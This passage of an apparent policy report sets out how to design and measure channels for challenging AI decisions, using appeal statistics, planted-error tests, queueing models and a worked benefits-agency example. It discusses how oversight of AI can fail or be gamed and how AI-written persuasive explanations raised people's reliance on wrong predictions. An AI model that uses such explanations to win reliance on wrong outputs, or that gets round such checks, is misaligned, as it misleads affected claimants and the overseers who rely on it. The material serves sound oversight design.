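About 3.6 million denials never went to appeal. If insurers would have reversed 80.7 percent of those too, patients missed out on about 2.9 million favourable decisions. The true number could be much lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some patients who didn't appeal may have had a strong case and been too ill to pursue it. The appeals data don't show how many of these denials insurers would have reversed.

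Comparing insurers' reversal rates doesn't help much in telling a working appeals channel from a symbolic one. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the denials appealed to it, while Kaiser reversed 51 percent. Centene may have made worse initial decisions or been more willing to correct its mistakes. An insurer could also lower its reversal rate simply by rejecting more appeals.

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that patients won about 90 percent of appeals but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. According to Potter, people have been sharing the first figure online as a 90 percent error rate. If 100,000 patients had their care denied, those percentages would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

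Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers drew a similar inference in a letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, that cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent in Medicare Advantage. She argued that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar figures, PxDx was leading customers to pay for care that their insurance should have covered. But even if the rates were the same, they would describe only the denials that people had appealed.

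The same problem applies to any AI system with a challenge channel. Suppose one makes 1,000,000 decisions. Overseers challenge 1 percent of them, or 10,000, and reviewers reverse 80 percent of those. If the reviewers are always right, the channel has corrected 8,000 errors. But the organisation doesn't know how many of the 990,000 unchallenged decisions were wrong. The table shows three possibilities consistent with this reversal rate.

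| Error rate among unchallenged decisions | Errors that nobody challenged | Share of all errors the channel corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 62% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 14% |

To find out which is closest to the truth, the organisation has to check some unchallenged decisions. It could pick 1,000 at random and have experts examine them without knowing what the AI decided. If they found 20 errors, the best estimate for all unchallenged decisions would be 19,800 errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13,000 to 30,000. By that estimate, the channel would have corrected only about 29 percent of all errors, despite its 80 percent reversal rate.

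### Better measures

A random check shows how many errors remain, but not whether overseers missed them or noticed them and kept quiet. The organisation therefore needs to measure several stages of a challenge.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted errors that overseers challenge | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. |
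| False-challenge rate | Share of correct decisions that overseers challenge | It is zero if nobody challenges anything. |
| Replies on the merits | Share of replies that answer the objection's main points, as judged by independent readers | A detailed reply can still be wrong. |
| Time to reply | Share of challenges answered by the deadline, including those still open | Reviewers can meet a deadline with an empty reply. |
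| Repeat use | Share of past filers who file again | Some people have nothing else to object to. |
| Later careers | Filers' ratings, promotions and departures compared with those of similar colleagues | With few filers, chance can produce large differences. |

Overseers, like AI critics, should be judged on both their catch rate and their false-challenge rate. Suppose two teams each review 100 wrong decisions and 10,000 correct ones. The first team challenges 70 of the wrong decisions and 1 percent of the correct ones, while the second challenges 90 of the wrong decisions and 20 percent of the correct ones. The second team catches 20 more errors but creates 1,900 more unnecessary reviews, or 95 for each extra error. That might be worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers, but probably not if they are small billing mistakes.

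Measures of reply time should include challenges that are still open. If reviewers answer eight challenges in 10 days each and leave two unanswered for 200 days, the average for completed cases is 10 days. If the organisation instead reports the share answered within 30 days, the figure is 80 percent, because the two open cases count as late. For decisions that take effect quickly, the deadline has to be short enough for reviewers to reply before harm occurs.

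Repeat use helps show whether filers think the channel was worth the trouble. The organisation should count people rather than challenges, or one persistent filer, like Arthur Purcell at the State Department in 1977, could make the channel look popular. It can also ask everyone whose case has closed whether they would use the channel again, since some will have had no further reason to object. Harrison recommended that someone like an ombudsman meet each filer afterwards to ask how satisfied they were with each stage. People might answer more frankly in an anonymous survey, if there are enough filers to hide who said what.

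Tracking careers takes longer, since a missed promotion may come years after an objection. Someone outside the filers' chain of command should make the comparison. A small organisation may need to combine several years of data, or pool data with other organisations, to distinguish retaliation from chance.

### Planting errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate by planting errors among real decisions, much as the researchers in Greece planted a wrong grade. Airports have long used a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice them.

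The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Here n is the number of planted errors, p is the expected catch rate, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard value for 95 percent confidence. For a catch rate near 70 percent and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.0025, or about 323. A margin of ten points needs only 81 planted errors. With 20, the margin is about 20 points, so the organisation couldn't tell a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches nearly all of them.

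The formula assumes that results are independent, but some overseers are more careful than others, so results from the same person will be correlated. If 40 people see about eight planted errors each, and the correlation between two results from the same person is 0.1, the required number of results rises by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.7, to about 550.

Eight errors are also far too few to judge one person. If an overseer's true catch rate is 70 percent, an estimate based on eight errors would have a margin of error of about 32 points, so a ranking of individuals would mostly reflect luck. The results are better used to assess the whole system, including how much time people have for each review.

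Planting hundreds of errors is easy among a million decisions but harder in a hospital department that makes 2,000 decisions a month. If the department planted all 323 in one month, about one decision in seven would be a test. Overseers would probably become more alert, so the catch rate would be higher than in ordinary weeks. Spreading the tests over a year would reduce this effect and help show whether overseers become less vigilant as they get used to the AI, which Spatola thinks organisations should test.

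The tests should resemble the system's real mistakes. Staff can reuse the AI's past errors with the names and dates changed. When the system is an agent, staff should sometimes plant a faulty procedure that produces a plausible result, as in the fruit fly case, because a reviewer who catches wrong answers may still miss a wrong method.

Overseers could game the tests. They might learn that the fake cases all have unusual patient numbers, or warn one another when a test is under way. If their pay depends on the catch rate, they may challenge anything that looks slightly odd, which is another reason to track false challenges. Managers can also cheat by planting obvious errors so that their department scores well, so someone outside the department should choose the errors and keep the list.

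That person also has to make sure no planted error reaches a real patient or claimant. In a hospital, it would be safer to run most tests in a simulation or on records that staff review later, since a fake emergency alert could draw a nurse away from someone who needs help.

Even safe tests may cause resentment. Meyer and Rowan argue that inspection lowers morale because it challenges the assumption that people are competent and acting in good faith. A caseworker who is already behind may see a planted error as a trick that wastes time. The organisation can reduce this resentment by announcing that there will be tests, without saying when, and by promising not to discipline anyone for missing a planted error. If most people miss the same error, the organisation should first look at the information on their screens and the time they have to read it.

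## A worked design for challenging AI decisions

Most of the evidence on challenge channels comes from people objecting to other people's decisions. AI decisions differ from human ones in at least five ways, which make some lessons from the older channels more useful and others less useful.

### What carries over to AI

AI systems make far more decisions than people do, and make them faster. An NRC panel can spend months on one objection, so it is a poor model for challenging single AI decisions, though it could still suit a dispute about a whole system. The speed of AI decisions strengthens the case for letting people object before a decision takes effect, because a claimant may have missed a rent payment by the time a slow review finds the mistake.

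An AI system also repeats the same fault wherever the same circumstances arise. This weakens the advice to settle disputes early and informally, since a quiet settlement can leave the fault in place for everyone else. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 public disputes over AI and other automated systems. One concerned an Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nearly half of those receiving this care had their hours cut substantially. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit of the whole system. It abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

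On the other hand, an organisation can correct a software fault for everyone at once, so even a rarely used channel may be worth maintaining. But a mistaken correction spreads just as widely, and organisations don't always make the corrections they owe. Idaho claimed its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. People whose budgets were cut argued that they had no meaningful way to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement. Pi and colleagues report that, fourteen years into the dispute, the state still hadn't fully implemented it.

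Officials defend their policies too, but a chatbot can produce a tailored defence of every disputed decision with almost no human effort, so a detailed reply is weaker evidence that anyone has considered the objection. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI-written explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and people's accuracy didn't improve. This strengthens the case for having a reviewer reach a view before reading the AI's explanation.

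Finally, overseers may know less than the system. Many institutional dissenters were specialists, which was reason enough to consider their objections. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Participants' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate between two AIs arguing opposite sides, but didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Even after a debate, they were wrong about four times in ten. An overseer who knows less than the AI needs a person or another system to argue against it. The problem is smaller in a benefits office, where staff can usually check a decision against documents and written rules.

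### The nine parts

This design is for a hypothetical benefits agency whose AI decides 20,000 claims a day. The agency's 400 caseworkers take claimants' calls, read late documents and check some decisions. The agency pays approved claims immediately, but a refusal or cut takes effect after two working days so that caseworkers have time to object.

1. One-step filing. A button beside each decision opens a box for a short reason, and the software fills in everything else. NRC staff objected to drafts more than four times as often as to settled positions, through a simpler process. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. The caseworker needs only the first kind, meaning a reason to think that an error is a serious possibility.
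2. A route for patterns. Caseworkers can report a suspected pattern of errors, and the software opens a case when objections of one kind rise well above their usual number. Analysts who can search the AI's records investigate. The Arkansas dispute shows why individual corrections aren't enough.
3. An independent reviewer. Reviewers work for a different director from the team that owns the AI. They read the claim and any new documents, and reach a decision before they see what the AI or the caseworker concluded.
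4. A deadline and a reply on the merits. The reviewer has two working days to answer the caseworker's reason, in their own words. An overdue challenge goes to the head of reviews, and silence never counts as a rejection. Users of the State Department's channel complained about replies that avoided their arguments.
5. A hold. If a decision would do harm that is hard to undo, a challenge keeps it from taking effect until the review ends. Other decisions go ahead, and the agency repays the claimant if the reviewer reverses them. This follows the rule that a hold should prevent more expected harm than the delay causes.
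6. A signature. If the AI's owner wants to reject a reviewer's finding, one named director outside both teams must sign an order explaining why, as a British minister does. There should be only one name. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.
7. A disagreement log. It keeps every challenge, including the ones that reviewers rejected. In Allegheny County, similar records showed that staff departed from a risk tool more often when its score was wrong.
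8. Protection. The agency sets no target for agreeing with the AI and hides filers' names from their line managers. Someone outside the office compares filers' later ratings with those of similar colleagues. The NRC's surveys show why filers need protection.
9. An outside appeal. A caseworker can take a signed order to an ombudsman who has access to the AI's records. Claimants keep their right to go to a tribunal.

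The third part has the best experimental support. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

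The full method would need too many people for the agency to use it, because a person would have to judge every claim first. Ties arose in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. At 22 percent, the agency would have 4,400 ties a day and need more than 360 reviewers to break them. It therefore uses an independent second person only when a caseworker objects. Berger and colleagues also found that the less accurate people gained most when the second person was highly accurate, so the agency should choose reviewers by their tested accuracy.

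British benefits appeals provide evidence for the ninth part, although the figures aren't specific to AI decisions. According to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026), tribunals revised the decision in the claimant's favour in 60 percent of the cases they decided at a hearing, or about 12,000 cases in three months. The prospect of a hearing can also change decisions. Claimants of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, must ask the government to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. According to *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026), the government conceded before the hearing in 45 percent of appeals against reviews of existing awards and 19 percent of appeals against first decisions.

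### How many reviewers the agency needs

If caseworkers challenge 0.5 percent of decisions, the agency receives 100 challenges a day, or one from each caseworker every four working days. At 30 minutes each, they take 50 hours to review. Nine reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews provide 54 hours, so the challenges fill about 93 percent of their review time.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for how long work waits when it arrives at random:

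average wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time / number of reviewers

Here v measures how much review times vary. It is 0 if every review takes the same time, and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average. The table assumes that v is 1.

| Reviewers | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 104% | Grows without limit |
| 9 | 93% | 42 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 15 minutes |
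| 12 | 69% | 6 minutes |

Nine reviewers can easily meet a two-day deadline, but if one is ill, the backlog grows by four cases a day. A tenth reviewer would cover the absence.

The formula also assumes that challenges arrive independently, which they won't if a faulty update affects thousands of claims at once. Suppose challenges double to 200 a day. Nine reviewers can handle 108, so the backlog grows by 92 a day. After 20 working days, 1,840 challenges are waiting, and a new one waits 17 working days. If the agency then fixes the fault and challenges fall back to 100 a day, the reviewers can clear only eight old cases a day, so the backlog lasts another 230 working days, or most of a year.

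Something similar has happened in Britain. In April to June 2026, tribunals received 55 percent more social security and child support appeals than a year earlier but closed only 9 percent more, and the number of open cases rose by 63 percent. Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026) reported that the wait was already about eight months before that quarter. Appeals can also increase without a sudden fault. KFF reports that the share of Medicare Advantage denials that led to an appeal rose by about half between 2019 and 2024.

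Overloaded reviewers may also do worse work. To get through 200 challenges in 54 hours, they would have to spend 16 minutes on each instead of 30. Bartolucci and Vivo show that cutting back on checks can be a rational response to a long queue, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. In one of their simulations, when risky AI drafts became more common, the reviewer went from checking any draft with at least an 11 percent chance of error to checking only those above 33 percent.

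The agency could double the number of reviewers to 18, but hiring and training them takes time. It has three quicker options.

The first is to group similar cases. Suppose the 100 extra challenges all concern the same fault. Reviewers examine ten of them in full and spend three minutes on each of the other 90 to confirm that the same correction applies. Together with the 100 ordinary challenges, this takes 59.5 hours a day, which 11 reviewers can do at 90 percent load. A claim with an unusual feature could get the standard answer, so a caseworker should be able to take a claim out of the group.

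Another option is to narrow what the AI may decide. Suppose the extra challenges all come from 400 claims a day by people with irregular incomes. Caseworkers would need 20 minutes to decide each claim by hand, or 133 hours a day, compared with 50 hours to review the challenges. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI relieves a queue only if reviewing and correcting its work takes less human time than doing the work by hand. Reviewing takes less time here, so narrowing the AI's role would make the staff shortage worse. Narrowing it may still be right if many errors go unchallenged and caseworkers decide these claims more accurately than the AI.

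The agency could also use a second AI to sort challenges. If it marked half of the 200 as simple enough for a ten-minute check, the work would fall from 100 hours to about 67, which 12 reviewers could handle. But the sorter might miss the same errors as the first AI, and having AIs debate each case may not help. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The sorter should therefore never close a case, and a random tenth of the challenges it marks as simple should get a full review.

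### One challenge from start to finish

On Monday morning the AI stops a woman's housing payments because a $6,000 deposit has put her over the savings limit. A caseworker who spoke to her last week knows the money is an insurance payout for repairs after a kitchen fire, which the agency's rules exclude from savings. The insurer's letter came by post and isn't in her file. The caseworker scans it, writes one sentence and presses the button to challenge the decision. Because the woman could lose her home, the software puts the decision on hold.

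On Tuesday a reviewer reads the claim and the letter and concludes that the claimant is still entitled to the payments. The reviewer then reads the AI's reasons and sees that it counted the deposit as savings because it had no document explaining it. The payments continue, and the reviewer tells the caseworker why.

The log contains 14 objections about one-off deposits from the past month, compared with the usual three or so, so the software opens a pattern case. Analysts find that, each day, the AI stops about 40 people's payments after a one-off deposit. They contact 200 of these people and find that the rules excluded the money in 30 cases, or 15 percent. The AI's owner agrees to have the system ask about large deposits before it stops anyone's payments, and three weeks later the change applies to every claim.

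The analysts also recommend reopening the past six months of decisions, but the owner refuses because of the cost. The director signs an order supporting the owner. The caseworker appeals to the ombudsman, who tells the agency to reopen the cases, about 4,800 in total. If 15 percent are wrong, the agency owes money to about 720 people, who would have received nothing if the reviewer had corrected only the first claim.

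### How strong the support is

Only one of the nine parts has direct support from experiments, and nobody has tested them together.

| Part | Best support | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-step filing before a decision takes effect | Case records | The NRC's two processes differ in more than timing and effort. |
| Route for patterns | Case records | The disputes are ones that became public. |
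| Independent reviewer | Experiment for judging without seeing the AI's answer, case records for working outside the owner's team | The experiments didn't involve formal challenges. |
| Deadline and reply on the merits | Case records | They show that empty replies frustrate filers, not that good replies improve decisions. |
| Hold | Reasoning | The agency has to estimate the chance of error and the harm. |
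| Signature | Case records | Nobody can count the proposals that ministers dropped to avoid signing. |
| Disagreement log | Case records | A log can reveal a fault that nobody then fixes. |
| Protection | Case records for the need, reasoning for most of the remedies | Few employers have measured whether retaliation falls. |
| Outside appeal | Case records | People choose which decisions to appeal. |

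### Published proposals

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes many of the same features for people affected by AI decisions, including easy filing, an impartial second look, short published deadlines and escalation to an outside body. Abiri wants people to accept the AI's authority as rightful, whereas the agency's channel is mainly meant to catch errors. These aims can conflict, because a courteous review that never finds a mistake might still reassure people. Abiri warns against such empty reviews and proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. The agency could publish its log in a similar form, without names.

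*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives more precise numbers for a different setting, in which an AI summarises a large group's views and participants can object to how it represents them. Each person gets at least three challenges per round, members of small minorities get extra ones, and the target for a review is four hours. Nobody has tested the scheme yet. A limit per person would prevent flooding, but it would suit the agency badly because a caseworker who files ten challenges in a day may be the first to notice a faulty update. Reviewing those ten challenges as a group would save time and still let the caseworker file them all.

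Some objections don't belong in the reviewers' queue. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates people who think a decision is wrong from people who accept it and want to know how to get a different one. A claimant whom the AI correctly refused because of a missing form needs help with the form, not a review. A reviewer also can't help much when the AI has correctly applied a bad policy, so the agency should send objections to a policy to the officials who can change it. People interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, raised this limit of review and warned of excessive challenges and attempts to game the system.

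### When the AI is the better judge

The channel could cost a lot, delay decisions and still make them worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to detect lies with help from a model that was 90 percent accurate. The participants were only 76 percent accurate, so they would have done better to follow the model every time.

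The agency's caseworkers can't override the AI themselves, but an independent reviewer won't always decide correctly either. In the study by Berger and colleagues, the person breaking a tie sided with the AI in 71 percent of cases when it was right, and against it in only 47 percent of cases when it was wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 challenges.

| Challenged decisions that the AI got right | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer reverses |
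|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 62 | 18 | 18 |
| 80 | 9 | 23 |

If the AI is right in more than about 62 percent of the challenged cases, the reviews do more harm than good. The agency can't tell in advance which row it will be in. Reversal rates elsewhere vary too much to offer much guidance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that US insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025 but 43 percent in one of the markets for individual insurance.

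The agency's reviewers should do better than the table suggests when a challenge brings new evidence, such as the insurer's letter. The 10 percent of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. The agency could therefore make a review easy to trigger but require the reviewer to name the fact or rule that the AI got wrong before overturning its decision. This should prevent many mistaken reversals, though some real errors would go uncorrected because nobody could identify the mistaken fact or rule.

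The delay is easier to limit, because approved claims don't wait and most other decisions take effect on schedule. The cost is harder to judge, because the same nine reviewers could instead check 108 randomly chosen decisions a day. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, those random checks would find only about two errors. Reviewing challenges would find many more, even if caseworkers were right only a quarter of the time.

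The agency should start with a trial on a few types of claim and have experts check a sample of the reviewers' decisions against the full evidence. Where reviewers reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones, the agency should stop reviewing individual decisions unless the challenge includes new evidence. Caseworkers could still report patterns, because an AI that is usually right can still be wrong about everyone in a particular group, such as people who have had a kitchen fire.
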